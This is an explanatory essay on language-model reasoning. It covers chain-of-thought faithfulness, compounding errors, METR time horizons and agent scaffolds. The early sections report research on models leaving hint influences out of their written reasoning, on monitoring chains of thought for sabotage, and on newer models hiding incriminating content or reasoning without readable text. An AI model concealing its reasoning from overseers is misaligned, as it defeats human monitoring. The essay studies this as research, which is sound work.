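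Similar problems occur without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases in which a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. It may support each answer with a plausible argument, but the two arguments can't both be what decided its answers. Reasoning models did better than other models on such tests but were not entirely faithful.

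Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as false ones. A network does billions of calculations, so any readable account must leave nearly all of them out. When they applied other tests to chains that had failed the hint test, in some models more than half of the chains passed at least one. In one of these tests, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed.

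An omission is not a lie. But the three-dot test measures whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, and an answer can depend on misleading reasoning. Suppose a hint pushes a model towards A, the model writes a bad argument for A, and that argument then leads it to choose A. Removing the argument would change the answer, yet someone reading it would not find out about the hint.

### Whether hard reasoning has to appear in the text

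The hints in these experiments are so easy to use that a model can read "the answer is A" and act on it within a single forward pass, without needing to write about it. Someone monitoring a model for sabotage is looking for plans that take more thought. If the model can't work out such a plan without writing, the plan should appear in the text.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in ten out of ten attempts, and added a clue to the answer of each problem. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, which made lucky guesses unlikely. Some clues stated the answer. Others hid it in a calculation or a brainteaser, and METR measured how often each model could solve these without writing out any reasoning.

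The models often failed to mention that they were using a clue, even a hard one. But when a clue was too hard to solve without written reasoning, they nearly always wrote out the steps for solving it. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which a model might have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. A second language model, which saw the problem and the chain of thought but not the clue, recognised 99.3% of the runs in which the first model had used the clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

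Models usually ignored the clues, so METR wrote a rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. It tried to counter this with prompts that encouraged concealment, and the results held up under modest pressure to conceal.

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 experiment. According to Dhoot and colleagues, who repeated it, Gemini models often followed a simple hint without mentioning it. They followed a complex hint, which required a calculation, little more often than chance would predict, and often wrote about it when they did. Dhoot and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the eleven models they tested. GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than chance when the hint was simple,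 and 5 points more often when it was complex.

Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether that drop occurred because the models were unable to work out a complex hint without writing, or because they were less willing to follow a hint once they had spelled it out. They also found that models usually wrote about complex hints even when they could have solved them without writing. This helps anyone monitoring current models, but if the models are writing out of habit, further training could remove it.

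Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show a more basic limit in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They asked Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models to make difficult diagnoses from patient records, and counted written reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. They then removed one fact, such as the patient's sex, and ran the model again many times.

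If a model reaches the right diagnosis in 50% of runs when the record includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't, that information made the difference in at least 10 of every 50 correct runs, or 20%. By this calculation, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed written reasoning, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

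This is compatible with METR's result. A model may need to write out its reasoning to compare laboratory values, while the patient's sex could affect its answer through a single forward pass along the way. Bürger and colleagues expect a chain of thought to reveal an influence reliably only when the model needs many consecutive forward passes to process that specific influence. This evidence suggests that reading the chain of thought is a much better way to detect a complicated plan than a bias.

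Models may also be getting better at keeping information out of their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its chain of thought, and includes less incriminating information in it.

### Where the working memory is

When a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, part of its working memory is outside the network, in the context window. The network still does the reasoning, but it could not finish without that text. Anyone who counts only the network as the language model must therefore treat the text as an addition, although it takes very little to add and the model writes it itself.

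When a model can reach an answer without its written reasoning, the network does more of the computation on its own than the text shows. Opus 4.8 does large multiplications mostly internally, while GPT-5.5 needs written steps for many of them. So the critics' claim that a network cannot do some multi-step task on its own may hold for one model but not another, even if both write out the same steps.

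Developers can also design a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can take extra steps without writing them out. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* adapts a measure from Google DeepMind that could track how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. The measure is the longest series of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a system can do before a result has to pass through something people can read. If a 60-layer network ran all its layers four times for each token, it could do roughly four times as much reasoning in a row without writing any of it down.

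## Whether errors compound over long tasks

Each extra step of reasoning is another chance to make a mistake. Yann LeCun uses this to argue against language models in general. On a slide from a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) assumes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. He concludes that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He made the same claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land. If he is right, more training of the usual kind will never produce a language model that can do a month's work.

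### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. It completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this to 0.5 gives the length at which it succeeds half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
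| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

The task length at which a system succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so a system that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks ten times as long. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% has this effect, though the improvement would look negligible on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that task length can therefore keep growing exponentially while the gains in step accuracy shrink.

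LeCun's formula is thus compatible with very fast progress. It still implies that any system with a fixed error rate will almost surely fail if a task is long enough, and that succeeding reliably is much harder than succeeding half the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a user who needs 99% success can trust the system only with tasks of at most ten steps.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford computer science site, accepts the algebra but treats these assumptions as a question for experiment. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun called independence a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). Fridman asked him whether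 a model might correct itself as it went along.

Errors need not accumulate when the system can correct them. If 1% of steps introduce an error, but the system has a 50% chance of finding and fixing it at each later step, the work is free of errors about 98% of the time, whether the task has a hundred steps or a million. With no correction, the chance of completing a thousand steps without an error would be about 1 in 23,000.

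A reasoning model can detect an error in its own output and start again, so a wrong token does not necessarily ruin its answer. Other mistakes cannot be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong customer. For a system that can correct itself, the error rate that matters is the rate of mistakes it does not detect or cannot undo, which is much harder to measure than accuracy on single steps.

### Adding up a long list

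Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning to test whether the error rate stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it answered without written reasoning. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The models also became less accurate from one turn to the next, which contradicts the assumption that accuracy per turn is constant.

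The models could have made more mistakes in later turns because the conversation got longer, or because they were reading their own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues called self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it. It may happen because a network trained to continue text also continues a pattern of errors.

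Earlier errors no longer reduced accuracy in Qwen3 models trained to reason. At turn 100, these models were as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. Their chains of thought also did not refer to their earlier answers, which may be why those answers did no harm. Models not trained to reason did better when their earlier turns were deleted, so a scaffold that does this can provide part of the same benefit.

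In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of numbers that each model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99% per step. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step between Gemini and GPT-5 would then produce an 18-fold difference in length.

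All of these models now have stronger successors, and the task is artificial. A model can also add the numbers in a list in any order or in separate groups, so the test does not require a strict sequence of steps.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The same question came up in a dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each additional disk roughly doubles its length.

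Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi but that their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and treated this as a limit on their ability to reason. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of Apple's puzzles had no solution. The standard Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, so this objection applies only to the study's other puzzles.

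*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the models had failed because Apple required a complete list of moves, which has 32,767 entries for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. When asked for a short program that would print the solution, several models succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This test was only preliminary, and the models had probably seen this textbook program many times. They also didn't have to produce the long sequence of moves themselves, since a computer would do that by running the program.

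Apple answered in a revised version of the paper, where it removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and noted that the collapse began at roughly 100 to 200 moves, well within the models' context limits. The first wrong move also came early, at around move 40 with eight disks and usually within the first 100 moves with ten.

This disposes of the explanation that the models ran out of room, but it fits the compounding formula rather well. A model that gets 99% of moves right has an even chance of a mistake by move 69. Because each disk doubles the number of moves, a steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse:

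| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation more directly. It labelled ten disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not help, and gave the models an explicit rule for choosing each move. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counting from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100, so the model moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, along the curve that the paper's model of small accumulating errors predicted. Because the models were given the method, a failure to discover it cannot explain the decline.

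Apple also observed that the models wrote less once the puzzles became too hard for them, which random slips would not cause. The models may have stopped short of writing out thousands of moves, which would support the complaint about Apple's format, or they may have had no workable approach to the larger puzzles. But the collapse itself is weak evidence that language models cannot reason.

### Voting on one move at a time

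A scaffold can reduce errors by voting on each step, as Wang and colleagues did with whole chains of thought. Suppose three independent attempts are each right 99% of the time, and the program takes the majority answer. In the worst case, where wrong attempts always agree with each other, the vote goes wrong whenever two or three of them fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

With three times the computation, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the task length with a 50% chance of success rises more than 30-fold, from 69 steps to about 2,300.

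*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER treats each move as a separate task, so the model never has to work through a long history that might contain its own errors. For each move, it discards responses with signs that they may be unreliable and keeps collecting answers until one leads by a set number of votes.

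Three-way voting would not have been enough, since an error rate of 0.03% would still mean about 300 wrong moves. A required lead works much better. With the same 99% accuracy and the same worst case, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 99ᵏ)

If an answer must lead by three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, which gives the system roughly a one-in-three chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of four votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in 96 million and raises the chance of finishing to 99%. Most moves would need only four attempts. These figures illustrate the method and are not MAKER's own settings.

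MAKER is good evidence against the claim that a system built on a language model must fail at long tasks. But its success depended heavily on the scaffold. The designers knew how to split the puzzle into steps that a model could do, and a program could immediately check whether two answers were the same. Tasks such as designing a new drug rarely offer either advantage.

### When attempts share their mistakes

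As with whole chains of thought, voting on steps does not remove shared mistakes. Suppose the model is again wrong on 1% of steps, but half of these errors are on steps it gets wrong on every attempt, perhaps because it misapplies a rule, and the other half are random. Three votes then remove nearly all the random errors but none of the shared ones, leaving an error rate of about 0.51%. The 50% length is 136 steps instead of 2,300, and a thousand votes would raise it only to 138.

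When an agent attempts the same real task repeatedly, the attempts tend to have the same outcome. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a test in which an agent based on GPT-5 attempted each of a set of mostly software tasks several times. Of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) discusses an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that all the attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

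The agreement concerns whole tasks rather than single steps, so it does not show exactly where the agents went wrong. But it suggests that having the same model try again often helps little. Majority voting also improved results only marginally on Sinha and colleagues' addition task. To catch a shared mistake, a system needs a source of information that does not make it, such as a test suite or a person.

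### METR's time horizon

The length of real work is difficult to count in steps, so METR measures it in human time. Skilled professionals attempt most of its tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the fitted chance of success is one half.

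A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. METR's tasks must not split easily into independent pieces, so it can't create a long task by stringing together a thousand short ones. MAKER's puzzle, by contrast, is long only because it takes many moves.

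Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the rounded values for several leading models:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The time horizon METR measures grew 180-fold in three years. These models still produce one token after another, so compounding errors can probably be reduced without a major redesign. Better scaffolds may have contributed to the growth, though, because METR tests each model inside a scaffold, and these results alone cannot separate the effect of better scaffolds from that of better models.

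The value for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could do almost all of the tasks in the suite. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, at roughly 16 hours according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

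The times that people need to complete the tasks are another weakness. When METR (2026) introduced the suite, it had measured these times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The horizons also depend on the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more robust than any single horizon estimate.

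METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete, or its horizon, doubled every 207 days. On 20 November 2026, METR published new results from a suite with much longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they show the horizon growing, as the earlier series did.

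The new suite also includes work that a program cannot easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. A lower error rate per step would not obviously help with this task, because a model can carry out every step of a bad idea correctly.

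### Whether agents have a half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results resembled radioactive decay. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing (a constant hazard rate) for each minute the task would take a human. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and it makes the 50% horizon the agent's half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

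The half-life hypothesis predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's original paper found that it was a sixth to a quarter as long. Success therefore falls off more gradually on long tasks than a single half-life allows. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in 2026 and concluded that the hazard rate declines as a task goes on, as if agents became more likely to finish once they got through the early stages.

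Zhao shows that this does not follow. Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task that look equally long, with a 50% chance of failing in each hour on one kind and a 5% chance on the other. If half the tasks are of each kind, 27.5% of attempts fail in the first hour. By the fifth hour, nearly all the surviving attempts are on the easier kind, and about 8% of all surviving attempts fail in that hour. The overall failure rate has dropped sharply, although the rate for each kind of task has stayed the same.

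Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is exactly as likely as completing a two-hour task once, even when tasks vary in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. If the hazard fell during a task, two short runs would both succeed less often than one long run would, because the short runs would go through the high-hazard early period twice.

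Zhao found the opposite for the five leading models in METR's first dataset, where two short runs did better than one long run. This is evidence against a falling hazard and suggests that agents may become more likely to fail as they go on, much as Sinha and colleagues saw in models without trained reasoning. But the result for METR's newer dataset depends on how METR obtained the human times, and tasks whose difficulty has little to do with their length could produce the same pattern. To settle the question, researchers would need to vary the length of the same task.

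OpenAI's figures for its own research work also fit a single half-life poorly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the typical lengths are three and six hours, a constant hazard would predict about 21% for the longer tasks. The kind of work made a larger difference than the doubling in length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one.

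## How prompting loops and scaffolds work

MAKER finished its million-move puzzle because the program around the model split up the work and used voting to choose every move. Most agents use a looser arrangement, in which a program calls the model repeatedly and the model's output determines the next step. Since 2022, researchers have added to this loop, usually to prevent a particular kind of failure.

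### The basic loop

In outline, the program does this:

```
history = instructions + list of tools + task
repeat at most 50 times:
    prompt = history                     # build the prompt
    reply  = model(prompt)               # call the model
    action = parse(reply)                # find the action in the reply
    if action is FINISH: stop            # test for stopping
    result = run(action)                 # run the action
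    history = history + reply + result   # append the result
```

Suppose a shop's software undercharges customers whose discount is 0. The first prompt is:

```
You can use a terminal. Reply with one line:
RUN and a command, or FINISH and a message for the user.
Task: orders with a discount of 0 come out 10% too cheap.
The code is in shop.py.
```

The model replies `RUN cat shop.py`, a command that prints the file. The program runs it and appends the reply and the output to the history. The second prompt therefore repeats those four lines and adds three more:

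```
RUN cat shop.py
def total(price, discount=None):
    return price * (1 - (discount or 0.1))
```

Python treats 0 as false, so `discount or 0.1` replaces a discount of 0 with the default of 10%. The model replies with a command that corrects the line and runs the shop's tests. The third prompt repeats all seven lines and adds:

```
RUN sed -i 's/discount or 0.1/0.1 if discount is None else discount/' shop.py && pytest -q
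3 passed in 0.02s
```

The model now outputs `FINISH Orders with a discount of 0 are charged in full`, and the program stops. If the program had left the file's contents out of the third prompt, the model would have had only its own edit to infer them from.

In this example, the program called the model repeatedly, kept a record of earlier turns, provided a working terminal and set a limit of 50 calls. The model decided to open the file first, found the cause, wrote the fix, chose to test it and judged that the job was finished. Within the 50-call limit, the program stops only when the model writes FINISH, so a model that wrongly judges the job finished will end it too early.

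*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), divides the work between the model and the scaffold in much the same way. It assigns understanding, reasoning, planning and proposing actions to the model. The scaffold controls what information reaches the model, which actions it can take, where the system stores its state and how it detects failures.

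### Reasoning before acting

If a loop accepts only commands, the model cannot write out its reasoning between them. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, one such agent kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain one. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) let the model write "thoughts" between its actions. The program adds each thought to the history, where the model can use it on later turns, but the thought has no effect on the outside world.

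ReAct also addresses the opposite failure, in which a model reasons at length from facts it has made up. Yao and colleagues gave the largest PaLM model three actions: search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, and finish with an answer. They tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from at least two Wikipedia passages, and on FEVER, where the model must judge whether a claim is true.

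| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, no actions | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions, no thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, with a vote among chains of thought if it found no answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |

In a sample of wrong HotpotQA answers, made-up facts or reasoning caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures but none of the failures with ReAct, where the model can get facts from Wikipedia but has to work out what to search for. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful.

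*ReAct*'s explanation for its gains is open to doubt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that success in ALFWorld came mainly from worked examples that closely resembled the task, rather than from mixing thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could lower performance. This sensitivity matters less for current reasoning models, which don't need such examples.

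### Notes on a failed attempt

An agent that fails and starts again with the same prompt may well make the same mistake. One early remedy, Self-Refine, had a model criticise its own draft and rewrite it. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, extended written self-criticism to repeated attempts at a task:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. An evaluator, which can be a rule, a set of tests or another call to a model, judges the attempt.
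3. If the attempt failed, the model writes a note about what went wrong.
4. The program adds the note to the next prompt and starts the task again.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, went to desk 2 to look for a lamp and failed. It noted that the lamp had been on desk 1, and on the next attempt it went straight there. Over repeated attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks.

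For programming, the evaluator ran up to six tests that the model had written. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, this raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On a similar set called MBPP, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The quality of the tests seems to explain the difference. Programs that passed the model's own tests were still wrong about 1% of the time on HumanEval but 16% of the time on MBPP. Passing ended the loop, so the agent submitted those wrong programs.

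Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests and the notes separately, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| | No notes | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% | 52% |
| Tests | 60% | 68% |

Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so this is weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense because without tests, the agent could not tell when its program was already correct and went on to make harmful edits. The benefit of Reflexion also depended on the model. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without it.

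### Reviewing an answer without outside feedback

In some of these experiments, the agent got outside feedback on whether its answer was right. In *Reflexion*'s HotpotQA test, for example, the program compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent retry if they differed. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens without that feedback. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. In the last column below, the program used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

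| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The answer key helps because the model can never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Without it, reviewing can do more harm than good, particularly when a model is already accurate. Suppose a model gets a fraction *a* of questions right. If a review corrects a fraction *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction *s* of its right ones, accuracy rises only if

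f × (1 − a) > s × a

GPT-4 scored 95.5%, so a review that corrected half of its wrong answers would still lower the score if it also made more than 2.4% of the right answers wrong.

Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from a poor first prompt. On a writing task with set constraints, Self-Refine with its original prompts raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1% in their tests. A clearer first prompt scored 81.8% without any review, and adding Self-Refine's review lowered that to 75.1%. On GSM8K, debate between copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0%, while a majority vote with the same number of responses, nine per question, scored 88.2%.

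These models are now several generations old, and they lacked the reinforcement learning that leads reasoning models to check their work as they write. More recent results are mixed. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier wrong answers did not mislead the reasoning models they tested, but in *BrainBench* extra reasoning led some models to abandon a correct first answer. Neither study repeated Huang and colleagues' procedure, so they do not show whether a current reasoning model would benefit from reviewing a finished answer.

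### Searching through partial solutions

A model that writes a single chain of thought may make a bad first step and never revise it. In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A model that starts with 4 + 9 = 13 is left with 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24.

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a program to keep track of several partial solutions at once. To make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, GPT-4 proposed possible next equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. In separate calls, it rated each partial solution's chance of reaching 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the five best and repeated the process until each solution had three equations.

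GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 fairly hard puzzles with a single chain of thought and 74% with this search. About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first equation. Extra attempts explain some of the improvement, but not all, because GPT-4 solved only 49% of the puzzles when it had 100 separate chains for each and one correct chain counted as success.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search involved about 70 partial solutions per puzzle and four model calls for each, or roughly 280 calls. There are at most 7,680 ways to arrange the four numbers, operations and brackets, so a short program could try them all instead.

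For the method to work, the model must also be able to judge partial solutions. This is easy in the Game of 24 when, for example, the remaining numbers are 1, 2 and 3, which are too small to reach 24. It is much harder to judge whether the first paragraph of a business plan will lead to a good business.

### Stored notes, retrieval and subagents

A long job can outgrow the context window, and the history disappears when the job ends unless the program saves something from it.

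Many scaffolds therefore store information outside the context window and retrieve only what seems relevant. Typically, the program converts each stored text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for the current request, and adds the closest matches to the prompt. Retrieval can also give the model facts more recent than its training data.

In *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems*, Sypherd and Belle (2024) suggest storing information that makes sense by itself, concerns a lasting feature of the user or task, and will be useful in the long term. A meal-planning assistant should save a user's nut allergy but not the fact that the user has rice, beans and tomatoes today. They warn that a model asked whether a conversation contains anything worth saving will probably find something.

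Subagents prevent a different problem, in which material from one part of a job takes up context that the rest needs. A subagent is another model call or loop with its own context window. A programming agent might use one to find where a large code base calculates tax. The subagent could read 200,000 tokens of code and return a 200-token answer, and only that answer would enter the main agent's history. The main agent then depends on what the subagent included, much as it depends on the summary after compaction.

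### Advisors, raters and commercial scaffolds

In the basic loop, the program runs the first action the model proposes. METR originally developed the Triframe scaffold for o1-preview. As METR describes it, before every action an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The program runs only the highest-rated one. Triframe can therefore reject a bad action before running it, whereas Reflexion can respond only after an attempt has failed. But the raters are also language models, so they may make the same mistakes as the actors.

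Commercial programming agents are simpler in this respect. According to METR, Codex takes one action after another, much like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent is also a simple loop, but it can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Their developers have also tuned the products for their own models. Even so, METR found that neither product had a clear advantage over its own scaffolds when it measured time horizons with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

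A to-do list should stop an agent from losing track of a long job, but it can also keep the agent on a bad plan. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan and identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach.

### Kambhampati's case for external verifiers

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that a language model should propose solutions and something more reliable should decide whether to accept them. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) base this view on two main claims: models retrieve plans roughly similar to ones in their training data instead of working them out, and they cannot reliably check plans either.

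The evidence came from planning problems in which every action has exact conditions and effects. In Blocksworld, for example, the goal is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked across a set of such problems. Models did even worse on Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same problems by renaming the actions and objects. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches systematically for a sequence of actions.

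In an experiment on graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Reviewing its own answers lowered its score. It sometimes produced a correct colouring, failed to recognise it as correct and replaced it with a wrong one.

LLM-Modulo is a prompting loop with an external verifier. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The model proposes picking up A and putting it on B. VAL, a program that checks plans, goes through the actions in order and rejects the first because C is on A. The scaffold puts this error in the next prompt, and the model might then propose moving C to the table first. The loop ends when VAL accepts a plan or the system reaches a set number of attempts.

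Any plan that VAL accepts is valid under the rules of the problem, however unreliable the model is. But the system fails if the model never proposes a valid plan. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the system solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of package-transport problems, but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems.

Real plans also have requirements that are harder to formalise. Kambhampati and colleagues propose using strict verifiers for requirements such as a travel budget and letting language models judge style. On a travel-planning test, preliminary results with automated checks were about six times as high as the baselines, but the starting point was very low, as GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 0.7%.

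### Reasoning models that can plan

The first reasoning models weakened the claim that language models cannot plan. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a study from Kambhampati's group, found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. It also solved 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, on which no earlier model had reached 5%.

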